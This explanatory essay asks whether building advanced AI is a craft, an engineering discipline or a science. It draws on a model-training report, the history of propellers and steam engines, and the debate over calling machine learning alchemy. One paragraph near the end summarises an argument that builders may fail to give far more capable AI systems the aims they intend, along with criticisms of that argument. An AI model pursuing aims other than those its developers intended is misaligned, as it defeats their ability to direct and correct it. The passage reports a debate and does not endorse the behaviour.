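# Is building advanced AI a craft, an engineering discipline or a science, and what does the answer imply for predicting progress?

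## How an AI model is built, and where judgement enters

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Programmers write a relatively short program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts existing text well, then adjust the numbers further until the model solves problems and follows instructions. They don't write the rules by which it answers. People who do this work disagree about what kind of work it is. Some call it a craft, meaning that builders rely on skill gained by practice, and that no theory explains the outcome or lets them calculate it in advance. Others call it ordinary engineering, or a young science.

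Whether we call AI development a craft, an engineering discipline or a science matters mostly for forecasting and reproducing AI research. Forecasts usually extend past improvement into the future. They may deserve less trust if that improvement came from practised intuition and lucky finds than if it came from a process that builders can calculate. Similarly, a published recipe is less useful for reproducing a result if it leaves out part of what made the method work. Neither conclusion follows automatically, and both depend on the part of the work in question, so this section goes through the making of one model in order.

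Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of June 2026, describes such a model in unusual detail. Microsoft first trained a base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) using 8,192 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. MAI-Base-1 has about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 35 billion are active at any moment. Microsoft then trained it further to produce the finished product, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft says the finished model does not lead the field, so it is an example of competent current practice rather than the very best.

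In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, warn that published accounts of this kind show only what worked, which makes every decision look obvious in hindsight. Lewis Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper. The two texts share much of their wording, so they count as one source, though one with experience of training models. The decisions below are therefore the ones that Microsoft chose to report. "Calculated" means that a formula or an earlier measurement fixed the value, "tested" means that the team compared alternatives in experiments, and "guessed" means that it relied on habit, convenience or judgement.

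### The architecture

An architecture is the fixed plan of the calculations that turn input text into a prediction. MAI-Base-1 is a transformer, like most current language models. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. MAI-Base-1 has 78 layers. In every second layer, the feed-forward step consists of 512 separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to 8 of them. As a result, the model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion to process any one token.

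Some of this plan is arithmetic. Once the team had fixed the number of layers, *L*, the length of each token's list, *D*, followed from the formula *D* = *L* × 256/3, which gives 6,656 for 78 layers. The ratio of 256/3 is closer to a convention. Microsoft AI justifies it on the grounds that other recent models use a similar ratio and that it gives sizes convenient for the hardware.

The choice of how many experts to use is a better example of how tests and judgement combine. The team trained families of smaller models with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts and found that efficiency kept rising with the number. It still chose 512, judging that this balanced the model's quality against the cost of training and running it. The team also measured some improvement from in-house tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, but used one of OpenAI's because it fitted the tools the team already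 had.

### The data

Collecting text mostly involves discarding it. Microsoft's crawl of the web took in about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for policy violations, adult content and the like cut this to 794 billion. Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left about 190 billion. The team then used another model to score the quality of general English pages and dropped the lowest 70%. After it also applied some rules of thumb about punctuation and word statistics, roughly 4.6 billion English documents remained from this crawl.

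The team then had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. For this it needed a number that says how good a mixture is, and it built that number from the loss, which is also what training itself reduces. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 37% would have a loss of 1.

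Microsoft measured the loss on nearly 40 sets of text that it had kept out of training, grouped them into five subjects, and combined them like this:

target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual text

Given the target, the search for a data mixture was experimental and used several thousand small models. The final mixture was 54.6% code, 5.4% mathematics and 1.6% general multilingual text. Good mathematical text is scarce, so the model was trained on each mathematical text more than five times on average. Far more multilingual text was available than the mixture included.

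But Microsoft chose the weights in the target without deriving them from an experiment. The 0.5 for coding reflects a preference about what the model should be good at. Microsoft also guessed that a lower loss on these texts would make the model more useful once all the later training was done. Microsoft AI more or less concedes that this is a guess when it calls finding the measurements that best predict later performance "a fundamental open challenge".

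### Trial runs

Nobody can afford to train the full model many times, so builders test ideas on small ones. Their main tool is the ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component and measures the effect. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, which describes a 3-billion-parameter model, gives a simple example. The attention step has to keep intermediate results in memory while the model writes, and a variant called grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several parts of that step share these results. To find out whether this lowers quality, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens to compare the variant with the standard version, and the variant did as well. MAI-Base-1 also uses grouped-query attention.

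Microsoft ran its ablations on what it calls a ladder, a series of models with the same proportions and increasing size. The smallest has 365 million active parameters, and the next three have 760 million, 1.5 billion and 2.6 billion. The team trained each changed design at several sizes and compared it with the current baseline at each, because the apparent benefit of a new method or dataset often shrinks as models grow. If the change passed, it became part of the baseline for the next round of tests.

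The ablations are real tests, but builders have to judge how far to trust them. The trial models are smaller than the final one, and the architecture trials were also proportionally shorter. Most used 100 to 200 tokens for each active parameter, while the main run used about 860. A result from the ladder therefore has to hold for both a larger model and a proportionally longer run. Builders have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that help with the extrapolation, but Microsoft has also reported a case in which the better of two data mixtures at small scale was the worse one at large scale. Adding another rung to the ladder would reduce the risk, but each rung costs more than the last, so at some point someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough.

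### The large run

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the collected text. In each round, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the program computes the loss, works out in which direction each parameter should move to reduce it, and moves all the parameters a little. A batch for MAI-Base-1 held 134 million tokens, so 30 trillion tokens required about 220,000 rounds. Two shorter phases followed, with 3.4 trillion and 150 billion tokens, in which the team favoured code, science and mathematics even more strongly and taught the model to handle longer documents.

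Builders rely on calculation most when they set the size of the training run. They measure it as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for MAI-Base-1. This is a rough estimate, not Microsoft's figure. Microsoft AI derived the compute it needed from scaling-law estimates, the planned number of tokens, its data-quality targets and the efficiency it had observed on its machines, and planned the cluster accordingly. Interruptions and slowdowns took up 51 hours, a tenth of the total, which implies that the main run lasted about three weeks.

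Within the run, builders must still choose dozens of hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. The learning rate, for example, determines how far the parameters move in each round. Builders usually let it fall as training goes on, commonly to a hundredth of its peak value. Microsoft ended at a tenth because it had found in tests that this gave better results after reinforcement learning, the next stage. Nobody could have made that decision well by looking at pre-training alone.

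Other decisions come up during training. Early in the run, the loss jumped several times. The team could have stopped, skipped some data or changed a setting, but it judged that the run should continue, and the loss recovered quickly each time. In the logs, the spikes coincided mainly with code and with moments when the router was sending too many tokens to a few experts, though these may not be the full cause.

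### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, the model can continue a text plausibly, but it has not been trained to work through hard problems or behave as an assistant. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides much of that training. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

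In Microsoft's version the model normally makes 128 attempts at each problem. The program compares each attempt with the rest of the group by computing an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 32 of 128 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all the attempts were correct, or all were wrong, the scores would not differ and the model could learn nothing from them. The team therefore kept only problems on which between 10% and 80% of attempts succeeded.

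The formula is exact, but it does not guarantee that the process stays stable over thousands of rounds. One setting limits how much a single update may raise the probability of a token. Microsoft AI found that this limit needed careful tuning, because the model's choices became more and more random if it was too high, and the model soon stopped trying alternatives if it was too low. The team built a small controller that automatically loosens or tightens the limit to hold the randomness near a target value of 0.3. This improves on setting the limit by hand, but people still had to choose the target and how fast the controller reacts. The mechanism can probably be called tested, since it did better than an alternative that the team tried. The particular numbers seem to fall somewhere between tested and guessed.

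Some runs also collapsed. In early versions of the system, tiny numerical differences between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them could build up until performance suddenly dropped. Going back to a saved copy from just before the collapse often failed, because the damage was already in the parameters. The team recovered by collecting good attempts from the failed run, training a fresh copy of the model to imitate them, and continuing from there. They trained three specialists in this way (for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety), merged them into one model, and gave it a final, lighter round of RL.

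### Evaluation

Builders test the resulting model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Scoring is mechanical, but small details can distort the result. Microsoft mentions one programming benchmark that mixes two ways of marking the end of a line, and how a model responds to this inconsistency can have little to do with its programming skill. Partly for this reason, the team used loss rather than the share of correct answers to guide pre-training.

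Someone also has to decide which scores count. On SWE-Bench Verified, another programming benchmark, MAI-Thinking-1 got 73.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.6%. When Microsoft had human raters compare the two models' answers on 1,276 everyday tasks, MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of the comparisons and lost 45%. These results are compatible, because the everyday tasks excluded anything that needed a coding environment and the raters' margin was thin. No calculation can settle which comparison matters more. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, Microsoft AI treats the human ratings as a direct sign of whether better benchmark scores make a better product, which is a reasonable judgement.

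### One process or several

No single word is likely to fit all of this. Microsoft could estimate how much compute pre-training would need before starting it, but learned how to keep RL stable partly by watching runs fail. Seen alone, the planning of the cluster would look like engineering, and the early RL runs would probably look like a craft.

The people who build a model may well see only part of the process themselves. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2025) believes that many of the leading models are built by semi-isolated teams, with separate teams for areas such as architecture, data, engineering and post-training (the work that follows pre-training, including RL). He jokes that each camp considers its own part the most important. He doubts that the work divides so neatly, and Microsoft's learning rate supports his doubt,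 because the team chose this pre-training setting for its effect on RL. The right choice at one stage can therefore depend on what happens at another.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training. If that continues, evidence about how well developers can calculate the results of pre-training in advance will cover a smaller part of what makes new models better.

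## What separates a craft from engineering and from science

Calling AI development a craft can mean that nobody knows why the methods work, or that nobody can predict how a model will turn out. It can also refer to how researchers find improvements, or to skills that a newcomer can't learn from a paper. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true where another is false. Historians of technology had the same problem with older trades, and their terms are useful here.

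### Knowing about nature and knowing how to make things

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002), in *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, splits useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge describes nature, such as the fact that water boils at a high enough temperature. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, such as those for making a cup of tea. Mokyr calls a set of such instructions a technique and compares it to a recipe. He cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that a statement about nature can be right or wrong, whereas an action can only succeed or fail.

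Science is the systematic attempt to extend propositional knowledge by making claims that evidence could contradict. Engineers design and build things in an organised way to meet a stated need, and they can use calculation or systematic tests to establish beforehand whether a design is likely to meet it. Craft relies on practised skill, without an explanatory theory or advance calculation. A trade can therefore move away from pure craft by acquiring either a theory that explains its results or a way of predicting them without much theory.

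Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, defines engineering similarly in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), but he doesn't require the result to be established beforehand, so a good violin maker would count as an engineer. His larger point is that engineering is more than applied science. Engineers need much knowledge that scientists don't supply, such as tables of test results and procedures for reaching a workable design, and they often have to produce it themselves.

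People also confuse craft with art, tinkering and alchemy. Unlike most art, craft has a fairly clear standard of success, since a barrel has to hold water whatever its maker wanted to express. Tinkering means changing things to see what happens, which a beginner can do, whereas an experienced cooper has learned from years of making barrels which changes are worth trying. Alchemists had plenty of theory, but it was wrong, and one of their main aims, turning base metals into gold by chemical means, was impossible.

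Polanyi called the know-how that a cooper can't fully put into words "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Physicists can state the rule by which cyclists keep their balance, but most cyclists have never heard of it, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

### Why an unexplained technique might stop improving

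In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr connects his two kinds of knowledge through the idea of an epistemic base. Every technique uses some regularity in nature, and its epistemic base is what a society knows about that regularity. The base can be as narrow as knowing that the technique works, and people find such techniques by accident or by trial and error. Other techniques can't be invented without a much wider base. It is hard to imagine someone stumbling on magnetic resonance imaging without knowing the physics.

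Mokyr argues in *Long-term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* that a technique with a narrow base, meaning little knowledge of why it works, tends to stop improving fairly soon after its invention. He reasons that someone who knows why a technique works can tell which settings to adjust, find faults more easily and waste less effort on things that can't work. Without this knowledge, each improvement takes another round of trial and error, and the gains get smaller or more expensive as the easy ones run out. Mokyr compares the base to a fixed factor of production such as land. A farmer can keep adding workers to the same field, but each of them adds less than the last.

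Mokyr's evidence is mostly historical. Before about 1750, he writes, the world had "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy" and medicine without microbiology. Economies grew by perhaps 0.15 to 0.2% a year, which doubles output in about 350 years or more. Later they grew by 1.5% a year or better, which doubles it in less than 50. The contrast fits his argument but can't prove it, because much else changed over the same period. Mokyr himself puts much weight on institutions and on easier access to other people's knowledge.

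The argument also depends on conditions that may not hold in a given case, most obviously that the base stays narrow. Mokyr notes that bases are usually narrow in the early stages of an invention, but that in the last two centuries they have often widened afterwards, sometimes because of the invention itself. A device that works for unknown reasons gives scientists something to explain. So a forecaster who expects a technique to stall must also expect that nobody will explain it in time.

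People have less need to know why something works when they can run many trials cheaply and measure the results. A farmer, by contrast, gets roughly one result per harvest, and Mokyr points out that in farming and medicine it often takes careful statistics to see which of two methods works better. One of Mokyr's examples seems to count against his own emphasis. Early modern armies used guns far too long for their calibre and took centuries to settle on better proportions, although experiments could have shown the best ratio rather easily. The gunmakers lacked a theory, but the more immediate problem seems to have been that nobody ran the tests.

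Finally, the small changes that a skilled worker can think of have to run out, which may take a long time. *Bottom-up or top-down*, an article on the origins of the Industrial Revolution, cites research by Kelly and Ó Gráda finding that productivity in 18th-century British watchmaking rose continuously without any major invention. Watchmakers knew some mechanics, so they could partly explain their technique, but they improved for a long time without learning much more.

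If AI were an 18th-century trade, Mokyr's tendency would be plausible, and I would expect it to be strongest where trials are expensive and no one finds an explanation.

AI only partly meets these conditions. Microsoft could train several thousand small models to choose its data mixture, which is cheap trial and error by historical standards, but it could afford only one full-sized run.

### Four questions to ask of a technique

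If a technique is a recipe with some knowledge behind it, we can ask whether anyone can explain why it works, whether anyone can predict what it will produce, how people found it, and whether they can write it down completely.

Whether a field can explain its methods depends on what its members know collectively. As Mokyr observes, a doctor can prescribe aspirin without studying the biochemistry behind it, but a chemist who wants a painkiller with fewer side effects may need that biochemistry. A good explanation should also tell practitioners when a method will fail and which untried changes are likely to help, so having a theory they believe isn't enough. The theory that bad air caused malaria led people to drain swamps, which helped because it removed the mosquitoes' breeding grounds, but the theory gave them no reason to put up mosquito nets.

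How predictable AI development is depends on which outcome is being forecast, how accurate the forecast has to be, and how much the new case differs from earlier ones. For instance, Microsoft's compute needs were easier to forecast than the collapses in its reinforcement learning runs.

People may have derived a method from theory, searched for it systematically, followed a hunch or found it by accident. How they found it does not determine how well they understand it now, because an explanation can come later.

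Know-how is hard to write down in full. A cooking recipe, for example, assumes that the reader can tell when water is boiling. Mokyr calls the ability to carry out instructions competence, and says it differs from invention as playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata differs from composing it. A writer can explain the terms in the instructions, but only by using further terms, so at some point the reader has to know what to do. People also sometimes leave out steps they could write down because writing them down would cost too much.

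In glassmaking, for example, a French company founded in the 1680s made superior plate glass by pouring it onto a perfectly smooth metal table. The idea was simple, but British glassmakers tried for decades to copy the process and, according to Mokyr, never matched the French quality. The sociologist Harry Collins found that modern laboratories trying to build a new type of laser similarly depended on personal contact. Secrecy is a separate barrier to copying. The Swiss glassmaker Pierre Louis Guinand found in 1798 that stirring molten glass with a fireclay cylinder greatly improved it. He kept the technique secret, but his son was later able to sell it.

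### Propellers that engineers could predict before they could fully explain them

The early aeroplane propeller is probably the clearest case of good prediction with limited explanation. Engineers had a general idea of how propellers work. As *1903 Wright Propellers* recounts, the Wright brothers concluded from wind-tunnel experiments that a propeller's blades are revolving wings that produce lift. But designers couldn't yet use theory to predict reliably how much thrust a particular blade would give.

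William Durand dealt with this by measurement in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1918). He and his colleague Everett Lesley at Stanford University had 48 model propellers made, covering the range of designs that engineers might want to use. The models differed in features such as blade width and pitch, which is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it were screwing itself through something solid. The team measured each model's thrust and torque, the twisting force needed to turn it, in a wind tunnel. Vincenti, who made these tests one of his main cases, calls the method parameter variation. Engineers systematically vary the features of a design or its working conditions, measure the performance each time, and use the results to choose a design.

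Durand needed some physics to apply the results to full-sized propellers. He assumed that thrust rises in proportion to the density of the air, the area that the propeller sweeps and the square of the airspeed:

thrust = *C* × *d* × *D*² × *V*²

Here *d* is the weight of a cubic foot of air in pounds, *D* the diameter in feet and *V* the airspeed in feet per second. *C* comes from the tests. For a propeller of a given shape, it depends on the ratio *V*/(*N* × *D*), where *N* is the number of revolutions per second. This ratio is the distance the propeller moves forward in each turn, measured in diameters. If a small and a large propeller have the same shape and the same ratio, their blades meet the air at the same angles, so a value of *C* from the small one should apply to the large one.

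Durand gave the example of a propeller 8 feet across, turning 20 times per second at 72 miles per hour and an altitude of 3,000 feet. The airspeed is 105.6 feet per second, so the ratio is 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66. The chart for the chosen shape gives *C* = 0.00685. With air weighing 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, the predicted thrust is 0.00685 × 0.071 × 8² × 105.6², or about 347 pounds. A similar calculation for the torque gives an efficiency of 74%. A designer could make these calculations without knowing how the air moves around the blade.

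The next step was to compare such predictions with real flights. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, tested five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane at speeds of 50 to 135 miles per hour, along with models of the same shapes. The efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher. Measurement error may explain some of this gap, because the team inferred the engine's power from calibrations on the ground, and the engine lost about 3.5% of its power between the first calibration and the last. Even if the whole gap was prediction error, the predictions were accurate enough to be useful, particularly as the error went in the same direction each time.

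Meanwhile, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the model results to examine whether engineers' usual physical explanation was sound. Theory later improved a great deal but didn't make the charts obsolete. A paper in the *Twenty-Second Symposium on Naval Hydrodynamics* (1999) describes a way of designing ship propellers from charts of systematic tests, supplemented by theoretical calculations.

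This engineering also involved some craft. The charts meant that the designer didn't have to rely on a woodworker's intuition about thrust, but Durand's model makers still shaped the wooden blades by hand. They used templates at six points along each blade and finished the surface between them by judgement.

This kind of prediction may fail outside the tested range, and the charts don't show where. When propeller tips later approached the speed of sound, the air behaved in ways that low-speed tests couldn't have revealed. Durand also had a physical argument for going from small propellers to large ones, while builders of language models mostly rely on fitted curves to go from small models to large ones.

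### Engines, drugs, violins and alchemy

Other cases give different combinations of answers. The table shows rough judgements, and each entry simplifies a long history.

| Case | Explained? | Predicted? | How found? | Written down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steam engines | In part | Roughly, from earlier engines | Mostly by trial and error | In part |
| Propellers around 1920 | In outline | Well, within the tested range | By systematic tests | Mostly, as charts |
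| Early drug screening | Poorly | Not for a single compound | By systematic search | Mostly |
| Classical violin making | Poorly | By the maker's judgement | By trial and error over generations | In part |
| Alchemy | Wrongly | No | By theory and trial and error | In part, often in code |

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Its builders knew that the atmosphere would push a piston into a partial vacuum, but they had no general theory of how heat produces work. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, and physicists worked out thermodynamics around the middle of the century. By then, James Watt and Cornish engineers had already built engines that pumped several times as much water with the same amount of coal. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this history to defend his field. It shows that a technique can improve for more than a century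 before its theory is complete. But knowledge of heat was growing during the same period, so the history isn't a clean counterexample to Mokyr.

What thermodynamics added was a limit. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, this gives 1 − 313/423, or 26%. Before Carnot, an engineer could extend the past trend in coal use but had no good way of knowing where it had to stop. This is a kind of forecast that trial and error doesn't provide, however long it goes on.

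Researchers who work by trial and error can predict roughly how often they will make discoveries without knowing which trials will succeed, provided that the chance of success stays about the same and they can keep testing. In the years before 1910, Paul Ehrlich's laboratory tested hundreds of arsenic compounds and found one that worked against syphilis, which became the drug Salvarsan. The chemists could write down how to make it, although the structure Ehrlich proposed for it turned out to be wrong. Nobody could have said beforehand which compound would work. But if, for example, each compound independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 600 works is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%.

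Violin making is the example closest to the popular idea of a craft. Polanyi thought it significant that scientists with modern instruments were still struggling to reproduce what Stradivari had made routinely. That may overstate how much knowledge was lost when Stradivari died. In blind trials that Claudia Fritz and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014, experienced violinists couldn't reliably tell old Italian violins from good new ones, and they often preferred the new ones. Modern makers may have lost some of Stradivari's methods but achieved similar results with their own.

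Alchemy fails for a different reason. Mokyr notes that it occupied some of the best minds of the scientific revolution, including Newton, and that by the 19th century chemists had a wide enough epistemic base to see that the search was a waste of talent. Early chemists also relied on false theories. René Réaumur and Torbern Bergman based their work on metals firmly on phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, and still produced useful results. Having correct theories probably mattered less than publishing work and testing it openly, which allowed chemists to reject theories that failed. Comparing a modern field with alchemy therefore suggests that its theory is false, its goal is unreachable or its results are closed to checking, which is a stronger criticism than saying that it lacks an explanation.

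### How AI researchers have classed their own field

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, called computer science an "empirical inquiry". They regarded each new program as an experiment, because researchers learn from building it and watching what it does. On this view, a field can be a science without starting from a theory. But someone still has to draw a general conclusion from the experiment, and a company that only wants the best model can often skip this step.

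In *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning NeurIPS 2019, Vancouver*, Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020) described deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as "a complex mix of art and engineering". They had organised the workshop and deliberately left science and engineering undefined, because they thought the boundary between them depends on context. That suited a meeting meant to get different groups talking, but it makes the description hard to test. The participants also disagreed about what theory should look like. Some wanted theorems proved rigorously from stated assumptions, while others preferred to probe working models and look for regularities. The organisers criticised a habit of undervaluing the second approach, which is much closer to what Durand did.

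Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* treats reproducibility, predictability and explainability as separate parts of scientific understanding. He argues that modern AI advances mainly through "operational rigour", meaning thorough testing and reliable performance, which takes the place of understanding. Benchmarks help make this possible because researchers can quickly see which method scores better and keep it, even if nobody knows why it does better. In Mokyr's terms, quick tests with clear results partly make up for a narrow epistemic base.

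Nguyen contrasts this with older fields, in which he thinks reliable technology typically came from theory. He grants that medicine often works with only a partial understanding of its mechanisms. Steam engines and propellers seem to be exceptions too. A more important difference may be in what the tests measure. Durand could measure thrust and efficiency, which were more or less what an aeroplane needed from its propeller. A benchmark, as Nguyen stresses, is a proxy for real-world performance, so even an accurate forecast of a model's score may not predict how useful the model will be.

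## The charge of alchemy, and whether a theory is emerging

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a large machine-learning conference that his field had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for a paper he and Ben Recht had published ten years earlier, and he complained that researchers couldn't explain their own methods. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. Researchers now understand some of their methods much better than in 2017. But many of them believed a doubtful explanation of one famous method for years, and nobody can yet explain most of what happens in a large training run.

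### What the charge claims

Rahimi made several claims at once, and other critics have added to them. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers found their methods mostly by trial and error.
2. They don't know why the methods work.
3. Without that knowledge, they can't tell in advance when a method will fail.
4. AI research therefore resembles alchemy, and society shouldn't rely on its products for important decisions.

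Rahimi applied the conclusion only to serious uses. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for "photo-sharing services", and according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) he was thinking of healthcare and elections when he asked for something better. The journalist Matthew Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, separates the charge from the complaints that AI researchers can't replicate each other's results and that nobody can say why a model gave a particular answer. The distinction is useful because a company could know why its training method works and still be unable to explain one of the model's answers.

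Rahimi's most striking example was a training run that broke after someone changed the way the software rounded numbers. It seemed to show that nobody understood training well enough to know which details mattered. But in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht reported that a colleague had found a duller cause. The run used Adam, a popular optimiser (the part of the program that decides how far to move each parameter). Adam works from gradients, which measure how steeply the loss changes as each parameter moves, and it keeps a running average of their squares:

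new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × (latest gradient)²

Adam divides this average by 1 − βᵗ, where *t* is the number of rounds so far, because the average starts at zero and would otherwise be too low. It then divides each movement by the square root of the result. Builders usually set β to 0.999, which the new rounding turned into 1. This could happen, for example, in a coarse number format with no value between 0.996 and 1. Rounding 0.999 down would give 0.996, which is usable, but rounding it to the nearest value would give 1. When β is 1, the latest gradient has no effect on the average and the correction divides by zero.

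Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was "a software bug, not an algorithmic bug". Anyone who knew about the rounded setting could have predicted the failure from the formula, so the example is weak evidence that training is mysterious. They stood by two others, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution. (Computers round as they go, so the order can slightly change the total.)

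Builders still run into failures like these. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which one program generated the attempts and another trained on them. Each program could either compile its calculations, which makes them faster but changes where it rounds, or run them as written. Training was stable when both programs compiled or neither did, but became unstable when only the generating program compiled. Switching off compilation in that program fixed the problem. Microsoft also saw collapses in its early reinforcement learning runs and traced them to tiny numerical differences between two pieces of software, which is probably a closely related problem.

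An even smaller difference decided the outcome in *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026). The training software rounded some numbers up or down at random. When calculating how to change the parameters, it could either reuse the random rounding from the prediction step or draw a new one with the same probabilities. In all three comparisons, models with 390 million parameters trained usefully with new rounding and failed with reused rounding. In one comparison, the final loss was 3.256 with new rounding, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3.9%. With reused rounding the loss was 7.314, a probability of about 0.07%. The paper also explains that reuse can do harm only if the incoming gradient depends on the rounding, which a builder can check without training a model.

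So builders can often explain such failures afterwards, and sometimes turn the explanation into a test for next time. Foreseeing a new kind of failure is harder. Rahimi and Recht suggested that this is partly because builders adjust a model's design until the usual optimiser can train it, so the design and the optimiser come to depend on each other in unplanned ways. An optimiser that reduces the training loss faster can then produce a worse model.

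Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much starker version of the charge in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They are concerned with future AI systems far more capable than people. They argue that builders who don't understand how training shapes a model can't reliably give such a system the aims they want, and may not survive the first serious mistake to learn from it. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers the larger case unsettled.

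Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where it needs evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics like those they are answering say that their own work will destroy the world. Still, they are right that an analogy with alchemists can't establish what AI researchers know. To find that out, we have to look at particular methods, such as batch normalisation, a central example in Rahimi's talk.

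### Batch normalisation worked, but its explanation didn't

A neural network with many layers can be hard to train because small changes in the early layers get multiplied on the way through. The numbers can become so large or so small that training stalls or blows up. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 as a remedy. During training, the network processes a batch of examples together. For each number that a layer computes, the method looks at the values across the whole batch and rescales them:

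normalised value = (value − mean of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

The same arithmetic is used to calculate the advantage in Microsoft's reinforcement learning. If one unit of the network produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the next layer receives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer changes so that the values become 20, 40, 60 and 80, the next layer still receives the same four numbers. The network can also learn to stretch and shift the result, so it can still use a different range.

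Ioffe and Szegedy explained the benefit by what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the output of earlier layers, which keeps changing because those layers are learning too. Keeping the output's mean and spread steady should give each layer something more stable to learn from. The explanation sounds reasonable, and its name made it easy to repeat. In an article written with a colleague for the magazine *ACM Queue*, Jacob Steinhardt points out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift. Other researchers still repeated the speculation as fact, and a paper from the same year already called the problem "well known". Steinhardt adds that he has disguised speculation as explanation in his own work.

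Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues tested this explanation in 2018. ShortScience, a site where researchers summarise papers, presents their test as the sort of small, focused experiment that Rahimi had asked for. If batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to each layer steady, making those inputs unsteady again should remove the benefit. The team therefore added random noise after the normalisation, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. The inputs now shifted more than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. Santurkar and her colleagues proposed that the method helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so the optimiser can safely take larger steps.

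Their experiment is good evidence against the original explanation, at least as a full account. It's weaker evidence for the replacement, because a method can make the loss smoother and also help in some other way. But the new explanation also implies that other ways of rescaling the numbers should help if they smooth the loss, even if they don't keep the inputs steady, and the team found that some do help.

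None of this stopped people from using batch normalisation. Rahimi and Recht said they didn't understand it but that it "works amazingly well in practice", a sentence that Rahimi accidentally left out of the speech. The blog post *Batch Normalization is a Hack* (2020) criticises the method for making one example's result depend on the other examples in its batch, but overstates its importance by crediting it with nearly every major breakthrough of the previous five years. Language models normally use related methods that rescale each token's numbers separately, which also avoids the dependence on other examples. But these methods descend from the same practical idea, which remained in use after the theory that came with it failed.

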